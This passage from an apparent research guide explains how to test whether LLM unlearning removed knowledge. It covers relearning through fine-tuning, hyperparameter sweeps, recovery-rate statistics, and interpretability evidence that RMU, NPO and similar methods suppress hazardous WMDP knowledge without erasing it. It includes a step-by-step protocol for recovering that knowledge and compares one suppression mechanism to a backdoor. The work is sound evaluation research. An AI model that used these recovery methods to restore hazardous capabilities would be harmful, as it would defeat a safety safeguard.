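| Epochs | Model retrained without the authors | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 |
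| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

After one epoch, the NPO model scored only 0.07 above the retrained model, which could be mistaken for near-complete removal. The gap was 0.28 after five epochs and 0.46 after ten. But this recovery data contained the tested answers, and by the tenth epoch the retrained model was clearly learning them too. It scored 0.365, higher than the NPO model after three epochs. So a tester who had only the NPO model and trained it for ten epochs couldn't tell how much of its 0.820 score was recovery. Long runs are worth doing, but they make it more important to use recovery data without the tested answers and a comparison model that was never trained on the forgotten material.

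More training doesn't always recover more knowledge. In the TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues, recovery of the missing book titles peaked at four of ten authors after 30 steps and fell to two by 60, a drop that could be chance. The R1 results are stronger evidence because they come from 103 held-out questions. There, the rate fell from 82.5% after ten exact pairs to 56.3% after 25. This may happen because the model starts to memorize the recovery items and gets worse at everything else. Scoring the model after every step, as Yoon and colleagues did, is the safest approach when the probe set is small enough.

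### Learning rate and optimizer

The learning rate can change the result completely. Chen and colleagues repeated the one-epoch run at five learning rates with AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. The last column shows the RMU model's general score on material it was meant to keep.

| Learning rate | Retrained model | RMU | NPO | General score of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
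| No training | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.581 |
| 5e-6 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.584 |
| 1e-5 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.587 |
| 2e-5 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.592 |
| 5e-5 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.550 |
| 1e-4 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.445 |

The runs in the middle of this range show that the RMU model still had the facts, but at both ends it appears to have lost them. At 5e-6, the model hardly changed. At 1e-4, its general score fell by almost a quarter, so the training had damaged it too much to show what it knew. A tester can detect the first problem by checking whether the loss on the recovery set went down, and the second by measuring general performance along with the probes.

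The NPO model scored highest at a learning rate of 5e-5, but its lead over the retrained model was larger at 2e-5. The comparison model therefore needs to be tested at every learning rate too. Tang and Khanna found an equally sharp threshold in a version of QwQ that they had trained to resist relearning. After fine-tuning on ten exact pairs, it scored 4.0% at a learning rate of 1e-4, 11.0% at 2e-4 and 72.9% at 3e-4.

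Chen and colleagues also compared optimizers, all at a learning rate of 1e-4. The retrained model's general score was 0.593 before training.

| Optimizer | Retrained model | RMU | NPO | General score of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.446 |
| SGD | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.592 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.592 |
| Adafactor | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.297 |
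| Adagrad | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.583 |

They conclude that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate, but a comparison at a single learning rate can't show this. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so small gradients produce tiny updates. AdamW rescales the update for each weight, so the same learning rate usually moves the weights much further. A rate of 1e-4 was too low for SGD and too high for AdamW. At 2e-5, AdamW brought the RMU model to 0.611, about the same as Adagrad at 1e-4. The choice between AdamW and Adagrad therefore seems to matter little if the tester tunes the learning rate for each.

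For the same reason, a tester shouldn't copy a learning rate from one study into a different set-up. All six of Deeb and Roger's rates are below 5e-6, where AdamW recovered almost nothing in the experiment above. They used Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount at each update, however small its gradient, and so usually needs a lower rate. A test that used their rates with AdamW could miss recoverable knowledge entirely.

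### LoRA or full training

LoRA needs less memory than full training, which makes a wide sweep of training settings practical. Full training can change any weight, which matters if a small adjustment can't easily undo the suppression.

Yoon and colleagues compared LoRA with full training on models that had unlearned TOFU authors through full training. LoRA brought the authors' names back faster and more completely, and they suggest this is because it updated far fewer weights. But they used a learning rate of 1e-4 for LoRA and 2e-6 for full training, a fiftyfold difference. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but without a sweep for both methods, the full runs may just have been too weak. The result shows that a LoRA run can be a strong test even though it needs little compute, but it doesn't show that LoRA is better in general.

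A negative result is more convincing if the tester has tried both. Deeb and Roger mention that TAR, a defence against fine-tuning, turned out to be vulnerable to methods like LoRA. If the unlearning used LoRA, the tester should also note whether the recovery run continued with the same added weights or started new ones, since this made the difference between 65% and about 3% for QwQ after ten pairs.

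### Question format and which words count

The recovery items can be multiple-choice questions, open questions or ordinary prose. Recovery is more likely when they have the same format as the probes, because the model trains on the kind of answer the test requires. Training on prose may restore access to a fact but leave the model bad at answering questions, which would hide the recovery.

Matching formats can also inflate the score, but giving the comparison models the same practice corrects for this. Łucki and colleagues matched their training data to the format of the unlearning data, using research texts for the RMU model and multiple-choice questions for the NPO and DPO models. Their figures for the three methods therefore come from somewhat different tests.

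The tester also has to decide which words count towards the loss. Suppose a recovery item asks where Tomas Verrick grew up, offers four towns and gives the answer as "B. Tolmen". Deeb and Roger compared four options:

- **Letter only:** The model learns to predict "B".
- **Letter and answer:** It learns to predict "B. Tolmen".
- **Question, letter and answer:** It also learns to predict the words of the question and the four towns.
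- **Plain text:** It learns to predict a sentence such as "Tomas Verrick grew up in Tolmen", in a different form from the one used for unlearning.

They tried these on several unlearning methods and datasets. Including the question worked best, though they don't say by how much, probably because training on the questions repairs more of the damage from unlearning. The letter alone gives the model very little to learn from, and if one letter is correct more often than the others, the model may learn to prefer it. But including the question means the leakage check has to cover the questions and all the answer options.

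### A recommended protocol

The following procedure combines the safeguards from these studies and fits a modest budget.

1. **Set one number of updates for every run**, for example 120 with a batch size of 16. If one recovery set is smaller than another, repeat its items until the number of updates is equal.
2. **Try about five learning rates, each roughly three times the last.** For LoRA with AdamW, 1e-5 to 1e-3 is a reasonable range, since all three studies that used this combination worked at 1e-4 or 2e-4. If the best result is at the edge of the range, extend it. Then try one or two rates close to the best one, because recovery can appear or vanish when the rate merely doubles.
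3. **Score each run before training and at fixed points**, such as after 5, 10, 25, 50, 80 and 120 updates. Measure general performance at the same points, so that a damaged model doesn't pass for one that has lost the facts.
4. **Give every comparison model the same runs and scoring points**, because picking the best of many scores favours lucky results.
5. **If nothing comes back, repeat the strongest runs with full training** and its own range of learning rates.
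6. **Try the settings on a model that is known to hide facts.** Deeb and Roger built one by storing birthdays in the first half of the network's layers and then applying unlearning only to the second half. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. Settings that fail on such a model can't support a claim of removal.

With two recovery sets, five learning rates and three models (unlearned, original and never-trained), the main sweep has 30 runs, or 3,600 updates in total. Chen and colleagues report that one epoch on TOFU's retain set, about 113 updates of 32 questions each, took around half an hour for a one-billion-parameter model. At that speed the sweep would take about 15 hours, plus scoring time. Larger models take longer. A tester who can't run the full sweep should cut the number of learning rates equally for all the models.

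A report of the result should also give the number of items and updates, the range of learning rates, the optimizer, the type of training and the total computing time. Without these details, "The facts did not come back after fine-tuning" could describe ten updates at a learning rate too low to change anything. Readers can judge how thorough the search was from a statement like "The facts did not come back in 10 LoRA runs of 120 updates, at learning rates from 1e-5 to 1e-3", and the next tester can start where this one stopped.

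## How to score recovery and allow for error

Deeb and Roger estimate how much knowledge survived unlearning with a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's after both receive the same training. The rate needs a correction because guessing alone puts it well above zero.

### Correcting the recovery rate

Suppose a probe set has 157 questions with four options each, and three models go through the same run.

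| Model after the run | Correct answers | Accuracy | Plain rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 113 | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlearned | 102 | 65% | 65/72 = 90% | 84% |
| Never-trained | 46 | 29% | 29/72 = 40% | 0% |

The correction subtracts the never-trained model's accuracy from the other two:

Corrected rate = (A_unlearned − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

In the example, this is (65 − 29)/(72 − 29), or 84%.

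We can see why to subtract A_never by assuming that each model knows a share k of the answers and matches the never-trained model's accuracy on the rest. Its accuracy is then A = k + (1 − k) · A_never, so A − A_never = k · (1 − A_never). Dividing the unlearned model's difference by the original's cancels 1 − A_never and leaves the ratio of the two shares. Here the original model knows about 61% of the answers and the unlearned model about 51%.

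The correction matters most when recovery is low. For example, Deeb and Roger reported a rate of under 35% for the birthdays after unlearning with gradient difference. If their control's 31.2% is the floor, the corrected rate is at most about 6%, assuming that the original model answered nearly every question correctly.

Some studies report the gain in accuracy instead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) does so for copies of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP. On the biology questions, the RMU copy rose from 32.9% to 69.4% and the DPO copy from 64.1% to 69.8%. Both ended at about the original model's 69.8%, but the DPO copy gained much less because unlearning had suppressed so little.

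Dividing each gain by the accuracy lost in unlearning removes this difference and gives 99% and 100%. But that ratio is unstable when unlearning barely lowered the score. It also measures how much of the lost accuracy came back, not how much knowledge the model has. The corrected rate doesn't depend on the score before the run, so it is a better measure of the knowledge left in the weights.

### Sampling error

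A different set of 157 questions would have given somewhat different scores. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error for the unlearned model's 65% is about 7.5 points either way. Deeb and Roger used two runs of that size and estimated their margin at no more than about 5.5 points.

The unlearned model in the example scores 36 points above the never-trained one, far more than chance could explain, so it kept some of the knowledge. It scores 7 points below the original model, but that gap could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that unlearning removed anything.

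The corrected rate is calculated from three accuracies, so it is less certain than any one of them. If their errors were independent, its margin of error would be about 22 points either way. The true margin is probably smaller, because all three models answer the same questions and an easy question tends to raise all three accuracies.

A bootstrap estimates how much the recovery rate could vary because of which questions were sampled. The tester draws 157 questions at random from the probe set, allowing repeats and keeping the three models' answers to each question together. The tester recalculates the rate for each of a few thousand such draws and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several questions concern the same person, it is better to draw people at random, keeping each person's questions together, than to draw single questions.

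Small amounts of surviving knowledge are hard to detect with so few questions. Near the floor, two models' scores can differ by about 10 points by chance, which corresponds to a corrected rate of 23%. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions. The margin accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. To see how much the training varies, the tester should repeat the run with another random seed or another split of the facts.

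### The bias from reporting the best score

Deeb and Roger's sweep of six learning rates and six epochs gives 36 scores for each model, and the highest of these is likely to be inflated by chance.

Suppose a model is only guessing, so its true accuracy is 25% at every setting. With two runs of 157 questions, the standard error of each average score is about 2.4 points. If the 36 scores were independent, the highest would average about 2.1 standard errors above the true value, so the tester would report about 30%. Picking the best epoch separately in each run, before averaging, would raise this to about 31%. The actual bias is smaller because neighbouring epochs produce similar models that answer the same questions.

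Every comparison model needs the same sweep so that it gets the same advantage from reporting the best score. Suppose the tester reports the best of 36 scores for the unlearned model, 30%, but fine-tunes the never-trained model only once and gets 25%. With the original model at 72%, the corrected rate is 5/47, or 11%, even though the unlearned model retains none of the removed knowledge. If the never-trained model had gone through the same sweep, its best score would also have been about 30%, and the corrected rate would have been about zero.

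If there are enough questions, it is cleaner to choose the settings on one set and report the accuracy on another. The luck that raised a setting's score on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. The tester can still search widely for the strongest run, and should do so separately for each model.

### Four models to compare

Each comparison rules out a different mistake.

| Model | What its score shows | Mistake it rules out |
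|---|---|---|
| Original, after the same run | How well a model that has the knowledge does on this test | Blaming unlearning for hard questions or damaging training |
| Unlearned, before the run | How far unlearning lowered the score | Reporting recovery of facts that the model never stopped giving |
| Unlearned, after the run | How much it can answer now | Taking the low score before the run as proof of removal |
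| Never-trained, after the same run | What the run teaches, plus guessing | Mistaking new learning for surviving knowledge |

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show why the never-trained model matters. They generated ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors, then trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Microsoft had released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so its original training data could not have included the answers. Even so, the model's accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

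Feng and colleagues attribute the never-trained model's gain to spurious correlations in TOFU. The model may also have become better at answering with a letter, or training on one question about an author may have helped it answer another. An unlearned model could gain for any of these reasons, and a tester without a never-trained model for comparison would count the gain as recovery.

If the recovery data contains the tested answers, the speed of learning is more informative than the final score. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compare the gains of the two models:

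r = gain of the never-trained model / gain of the unlearned model

A value of 1 means both models gained equally, while 0.25 means the unlearned model gained four times as much as the other. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, also measures recovery against a model trained only on the retain data.

A tester without a never-trained model can calculate the corrected rate for several assumed floors. With the example's scores of 72% and 65%, the results are:

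| Assumed accuracy of a never-trained model | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing) | 85% |
| 40% | 78% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 65% | 0% |

The conclusion that some knowledge survived holds unless the run could have taught a model with no knowledge of the facts to score about 65%. That would take a serious leak or very guessable questions, and the earlier checks on the recovery set should reveal either. The assumed floor matters much more when the score is low. If the unlearned model had reached only 35%, a true floor of 25% would give a corrected rate of 21%, while a true floor of 35% would mean no recovery.

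### Ways of scoring an answer

Whether a model seems to have recovered a fact can depend on the scoring method. Suppose the question is where the invented novelist Ilse Varnholt grew up, and the answer is Brask.

| Scoring method | What counts as recovery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The option "Brask" gets the highest probability | Guessing earns points, and the model may be unable to write the answer |
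| Probability of the answer text | "Brask" becomes more probable | Every town name may have become more probable |
| Keyword match | The answer contains "Brask" | It accepts "not Brask" and rejects a misspelling |
| Overlap with the old answer | The new answer repeats the old one's words in order | A wrong answer in the old wording scores well |
| Judged free text | A person or another model finds the answer correct | The judge can be wrong or too generous |

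**Multiple choice.** There are two common ways to read off a model's choice, and Feng and colleagues found that they can disagree. One shows the model the question with its four options and takes the letter with the highest probability. The other shows only the question and compares the probabilities of the four answer texts. With q for the question, p for the question with its options, and |a| for the length of answer text a, the two rules are:

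Letter choice = argmax over letters ℓ of Pr(ℓ | p)

Text choice = argmax over answers a of (1/|a|) · log Pr(a | q)

Dividing an answer's score by its length keeps long answers from ranking lower just because they have more words. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models fine-tuned on retain data tended to regain the original model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when scored by letter. Scoring by text showed no similar recovery, particularly for NPO. In a related test, Feng and colleagues put an optimized string of text before each question. Accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

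Feng and colleagues call such results inconclusive, but success in one format is stronger evidence than failure in another. If a model can reliably pick the right multiple-choice answer, and neither guessing nor the recovery fine-tuning can explain it, the information must be in its weights. Failure in another format shows only that the model can't use the information in that format. But each extra format gives the tester another chance of a lucky result, so the comparison models have to answer in every format too.

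Measuring the **probability of the answer text** can detect recovery before the model's chosen answer changes. To check that the change is specific to the right answer, "Brask", the tester can also measure the probability of wrong towns such as "Pell" and "Tolmen". If all three have become ten times as probable, the run has probably taught the model to name towns rather than where Varnholt grew up.

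**Keyword matching** is simple and works well for unusual names. Yoon and colleagues required the author's exact full name, which makes a false success unlikely but counts a nearly correct name as a failure. A tester can report exact and partial matches separately, and should read some of the answers to catch those that contain the keyword only in a denial or a list of several towns.

**Overlap with the old answer.** ROUGE-L is the usual measure of this overlap. Suppose the old answer was "Ilse Varnholt grew up in the town of Brask". The wrong answer "Ilse Varnholt grew up in the town of Pell" matches eight of the nine words and scores 0.89 for recall, the share of the old answer that it repeats. The correct answer "Brask" scores only 0.11. Overlap is a good measure for memorized passages, where the model had to forget the exact wording, but a poor one for single facts.

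**Judged free text.** Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared ROUGE-L with human judgments of 360 answers and found poor agreement. Yes-or-no verdicts from a language model judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response, matched the human judgments almost perfectly. A yes-or-no question about one fact is also stricter than a quality score from 1 to 10. The tester should hide from the judge which model wrote each answer and have a person check a sample of the verdicts.

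Another advantage of open-ended questions is that lucky guesses are rare. Singh and colleagues asked for specific names, dates and places from little-known historical events. After unlearning with gradient difference, a model answered 2% of these questions correctly. After fine-tuning on unrelated data, it answered 51% correctly, compared with 76% for the original model. Large recoveries therefore also occur on tests that aren't multiple-choice.

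In their figures, a fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every rewording of the question. This finds more hidden knowledge, but with 15 rewordings it also raised the original model's score by 31%, so all the comparison models must be tested with the same rewordings. The rule is unsuitable for multiple choice, because a model guessing independently among four options would get at least one of 15 attempts right about 99% of the time.

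Dorna and colleagues tested the scoring methods by training 30 versions of a small Llama model on a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar text without those facts. They then calculated how often each method would score a model with the facts above one without them, where 50% is chance. The rate was 79% for ROUGE, 82% for the probability of the answer, 92% for extraction strength and 95% for the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers.

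These rankings may not carry over to other models. When Dorna and colleagues combined this test with others, ROUGE ranked eighth of 12 measures, but in *Open-MMUnlearning* ROUGE-L ranked second of 13. Before relying on a measure, a tester should confirm that it clearly separates the original model from the never-trained one on the probes the test will use.

### When a higher score is not specific recovery

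A 2026 experiment on six public copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology material shows how much a single accuracy can hide. The researcher fine-tuned the copies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy on the biology questions and on MMLU. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. Three of the copies gave these results:

| Method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
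|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

The RMU result is the clearest. Biology accuracy returned almost completely while general accuracy fell slightly, so the model had not just become better at answering questions overall. Ataee and Triantafillou saw the same pattern in their RMU copy, whose general accuracy stayed at 65%. Its accuracy on related biology questions, which unlearning was meant to preserve, rose from 60% to 77.5%, so fine-tuning also repaired damage to that knowledge.

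The gradient-difference model started near chance on both tests and gained almost 30 points on each. The run had repaired its general ability to answer questions, and the biology gain may be part of that repair. School mathematics doesn't teach biology, so the weights probably still held some of the knowledge. But the result can't show that unlearning had suppressed biology in particular.

The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so nobody could have learned any biology from its written answers. Yet its multiple-choice accuracy in biology nearly doubled, to 49%. With more than a thousand questions, that can't be luck, so the weights must carry relevant information. Multiple-choice accuracy is therefore better evidence than written answers of what the weights contain, but worse evidence of what a user could get out of the model.

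The researcher also read the models' explanations for a small sample of answers recovered by a different intervention, which removed one direction from the models' activations and raised the RMU copy's accuracy to 53.9%. The explanations supported only 40% of that copy's newly correct answers, and 47% of those from a copy treated with a variant of RMU. The other explanations contradicted the chosen option, were unrelated to it or made no sense. The researcher found a similar pattern in a smaller check after the mathematics training, but knew which answers came from which model.

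Unlearning had damaged the two models' ability to explain things in general. Even when they had been right both before and after the intervention, only 60% to 63% of their explanations supported the answer. Some lucky guesses are also unavoidable. If a model scores 54% on four-option questions and guesses whenever it doesn't know, more than a quarter of its correct answers are luck. The corrected rate already allows for those guesses because it subtracts the floor. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that more than half of the recovered knowledge was an illusion.

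### What a report of the test should state

In addition to the training settings, a report should give readers what they need to check the score:

- the number of probe questions, their format, and how many separate people or subjects they cover
- the accuracy of all four comparison models, with margins of error
- the plain and corrected recovery rates, and whether the floor was measured or assumed
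- how many settings, recovery sets and question formats the tester tried, how the tester chose the reported result, and whether every model had the same search
- results in at least two formats, one of which requires the model to write the answer
- how much the never-trained model gained from the run, which covers part of what Feng and colleagues want testers to disclose about information added during a test
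- scores on general questions and on closely related retained knowledge, before and after the run
- who or what judged the written answers, and how often a person agreed with the judge
- a random sample of answers from each model, including wrong ones, unless they contain hazardous or private information

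## Why a short training run can bring back facts it never mentions

A recovery run on some novelists' home towns can bring back the home town of another novelist, Ilse Varnholt, even though its training data never mentions her. This can happen if a single change to the network suppressed all the towns. The run only has to reverse that change to bring back Varnholt's town, because the weights still contain it.

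### A small model of shared suppression

Suppose a model has to choose between two towns, Brask and Tolmen, and Brask is right. Let s be the score it gives Brask minus the score it gives Tolmen. The probability that it picks Brask is

P(Brask) = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the difference grows.

Before unlearning, the stored fact adds k = 4 to the score of the right answer, so the model picks Brask with probability σ(4), or 0.98. Unlearning leaves k unchanged but subtracts a penalty, b = 6, from whichever answer a stored fact supports. The net effect on the right answer's score is now 4 − 6 = −2, so the probability falls to σ(−2), or 0.12. The same penalty applies to every fact in the forget set.

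The tester then trains the model on the other novelists' towns. The penalty b also keeps the model from giving those answers, so the training reduces b. Once b reaches 0, the model again picks Brask with a probability of 0.98.

| What unlearning did to the fact about Varnholt | Before the recovery run | After training on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed it with a shared penalty | 0.12 | 0.98 |
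| Suppressed it with a penalty of its own | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Removed it (k = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the fact was removed, the model has no stored information favoring either town, so lifting the penalty changes nothing and the model still has to guess after the run. If each fact had its own penalty, training on the other facts would leave Varnholt's penalty in place, and the test would miss a fact the model still stores.

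A probability of 0.12 is so far below chance that it would itself show that the model still had the fact. With a shared penalty of 4, the model would pick Brask half the time, as if the fact were gone. Only the recovery run would distinguish the two cases, because the probability of the correct answer would rise to 0.98 if the fact had been suppressed and stay at 0.5 if it had been removed.

The model also shows why a short run can be enough. Suppose the recovery set has n facts, each with its own k, and the loss is the average of −log σ(k − b) over them. At the start of the run, the slopes of the loss are

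∂L/∂b = 0.88 and ∂L/∂kᵢ = −0.88/n

Every fact in the recovery set helps lower b, but only one fact raises each k, so with 100 facts, plain gradient descent lowers b 100 times as fast as it raises any single k. At a learning rate of 1, ten updates reduce b from 6 to about 2 and raise the probability of the right answer about Varnholt to 0.88, while the k of each trained fact rises by only 0.04. The run therefore undoes most of the suppression before it teaches the model much about any one novelist. Progress then slows because the loss is already low, and raising the probability to 0.98 takes about 50 more updates.

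The same difference in speed suggests why unlearning would suppress facts rather than remove them. Gradient ascent on 100 facts raises b 100 times as fast as it lowers each k. By the time b reaches 6, each k has fallen only from 4 to 3.94.

Unlearning can also remove part of a fact and suppress the rest. AdamW's rescaled updates would change b and k at about the same speed, so unlearning might end with k = 1 and b = 3, which also gives a difference of −2. If a recovery run brought b back to 0, the model would pick Brask with probability σ(1), or 0.73. The corrected recovery rate would be (0.73 − 0.5)/(0.98 − 0.5), or 48%, even though only a quarter of the original k was left. A recovery rate therefore doesn't directly measure how strongly the weights still encode a fact.

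In TOFU, unlearning made the sentence template hard to produce, which may act as a shared penalty of this kind. A penalty covering every school subject would also explain why Deeb and Roger could restore answers in one subject by training on others.

The shared penalty is only an illustration. Suppression in a real network is not confined to one number, a recovery run also changes many other things, and a different mechanism could produce the same scores. Researchers have to examine the models' internals to find out what unlearning did.

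### Recovery through associated words

Hu and colleagues suggested that training on one word can also bring back a second word the model had learned with it. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b on lists of common English names, with the pair "Anthony Mark" repeated in some of the lists. They then made the model unlearn the lists until it no longer produced the pair. The recovery text was the beginnings of the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". After training on this text, the model could produce "Anthony Mark" again, and did so more often when the original lists had repeated the pair more times.

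This fits the Hermione Granger experiment, because the names that stayed in the recovery text appear near hers throughout the novels. However, the name lists don't show whether unlearning had weakened the link between the two words or only made both harder to produce. The recovery text also repeated parts of the forgotten lists, so it may have undone suppression of the lists as a whole.

### A network small enough to read

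In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks whose weights they could interpret directly. Each network received a list of true-or-false variables and had to answer yes if all the variables in at least one of several groups were true. One example had 16 variables in four groups of four. Each group stood for a concept that a larger model might know. Some neurons had large weights on the variables of one group and pushed the output toward yes when all of those variables were true. Other neurons helped prevent the network from answering yes when no group was entirely true.

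The researchers made these networks forget a group in three ways:

- **Gradient ascent** works as it does in language models.
- **The task-vector method** trains a copy of the network further on the group, records how the weights change, and then changes the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction.
- **Distillation** trains a second network to imitate the first, using only data about the other groups.

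They chose settings at which the network no longer recognized the erased group but still recognized the others. Then they fine-tuned the network for up to 60 epochs and counted the erased group as recovered once the network recognized 80% of its examples. The table gives the median number of epochs this took when the groups had no variables in common.

| Method | Trained on the erased group | Trained on all groups | Trained only on the other groups |
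|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37, in the 46% of runs that recovered |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14, in the 83% of runs that recovered |
| Distillation | 17 | No recovery | No recovery |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method stopped the networks from recognizing the erased group but barely changed the weights that had encoded it. The cosine distance between those weights and the originals was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions.

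In the distilled network, the distance was about 1. That alone doesn't prove the knowledge was missing, since a new network could encode the same group in different neurons. But the distilled network had never trained on examples of the group, and training on the other groups never made it recognize the missing one. It therefore served much the same purpose as a never-trained model, and it suggests that data about the other groups did not teach the missing one.

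### Recovery largely reversed the weight changes

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why training on other groups of facts can bring back the erased group. Unlearning might be so fragile that almost any small change to the weights disrupts it. Alternatively, training on the other groups might push the weights back to where they were before unlearning, because the groups depend partly on the same features.

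To distinguish these, they compared two changes in the weights for each neuron and group. The first, d₀, is the change needed to get from the unlearned network back to the original. The second, d_f, is the change that fine-tuning actually made. They split d_f into a part along the line of d₀ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

Parallel fraction = ‖d_f∥‖ / ‖d_f‖

where d_f∥ is the part along d₀ and the bars stand for length. A value of 1 means that the whole change was along that line. After the task-vector method, the averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, and gradient ascent gave similar results. For comparison, random changes to the weights of a group of four variables would average about 0.42.

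Random drift is therefore a poor explanation. However, the fraction is positive whether the weights move back toward the original or further away from it, so it doesn't show which way they moved. The return of the erased group suggests they moved back. The variables in a group also have interchangeable roles, so training may tend to change their weights together for any reason. This would raise the fraction even if fine-tuning weren't undoing the earlier change.

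The weights for the other groups changed about as much as those for the erased group. Fine-tuning seems to have reversed the effects of unlearning throughout the network, and the erased group returned with the rest. A shared penalty would produce the same pattern. Two-layer networks are much simpler than language models, so this result is only a reason to look for something similar in language models.

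### RMU adds noise that can be cleared

In 2024, researchers examined how RMU's fixed random vector affects the released copy of Zephyr-7B. On hazardous questions, the copy's activations differed greatly from the original model's from layer 8 onward, and their overall size jumped at layer 8.

Hazardous text appeared to make the model add a large amount of noise to the activations that all later layers use. This would explain why it wrote gibberish on those subjects but could still write normally on others. The noise had one fixed direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, so it changed the activations in the same pattern each time a subject came up.

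When the researchers stopped the model from adding noise in these two directions, it mostly wrote coherent text again. It also regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% of it on the cybersecurity questions. Blocking the same two directions for every question can't indicate which option is correct on each one, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the model already.

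The accuracy that was not recovered might suggest that RMU had removed some of the knowledge. In one case, the model wrote a fluent sentence denying that any answer was known, although the original model had given one. The researchers suggested that RMU had repurposed neurons that used to help with such questions, so that they now produced noise instead. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

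Most of the remaining knowledge also seems to have been in the weights, at least for biology. Łucki and colleagues likewise recovered most of the unlearned capabilities by removing specific directions, but they recovered more by fine-tuning. Training on their ten general biology texts restored about 92% of the accuracy that the same RMU model had lost. Fine-tuning can adjust the repurposed neurons as well as reduce the noise, so it may undo damage that remains after the noise is gone.

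The noise is a more concrete version of the shared penalty. It makes every word in an affected text harder to predict, so training on any such text pushes the model to reduce the noise. Reducing it can also restore answers about other facts that the same noise had disrupted.

### Neurons that work against a stored fact

*Erase or Hide?* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026) describes a different form of suppression. It uses attribution, which estimates how much each neuron raises or lowers the score of a particular answer. Attribution can distinguish cases that produce the same score. If some neurons add 4 to the score of "Brask" and others subtract 4, the total is zero, the same as if no neuron contributed anything.

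The researchers found that widely used unlearning methods created neurons that hide the knowledge by lowering the answer's score. They call these spurious unlearning neurons. If unlearning had erased the fact, the positive contributions to that score should have shrunk instead. Retraining brought back a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge, both when the new data included private information and when it was an ordinary instruction-following dataset.

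The paper also introduces an unlearning method that limits the growth of negative contributions. Models treated with it recovered less of the unlearned knowledge in both kinds of retraining. This is some evidence that the negative contributions made the other models vulnerable, because limiting them should make little difference if they were only a by-product. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the new method could also have affected the models in other ways.

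### Twenty-three models that had unlearned cybersecurity

Both forms of suppression appear in a broader Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the methods tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

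The study tested 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers themselves. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

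A model guessing at random would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time. The true baseline here is probably higher, because the questions the original model got right include some whose wording gives the answer away. Testing a never-trained model would measure how much higher it is. Still, the result shows that a model can score low on letter choices while clearly preferring the right answers.

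The models suppressed their answers in two main ways. ("Hiding" is an effect of training here and doesn't mean that a model deliberately withholds what it knows.)

In the first group, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal calculations, much like the noise in RMU. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the usual letter-choice test belonged to this group. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that particular inputs activate.

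In the second, the model seems to work out the answer partway through its layers, but later layers suppress it before it reaches the output. This happened with gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR. Some neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and sometimes several hundred times as active with TAR.

### Undoing one direction or a few dozen neurons

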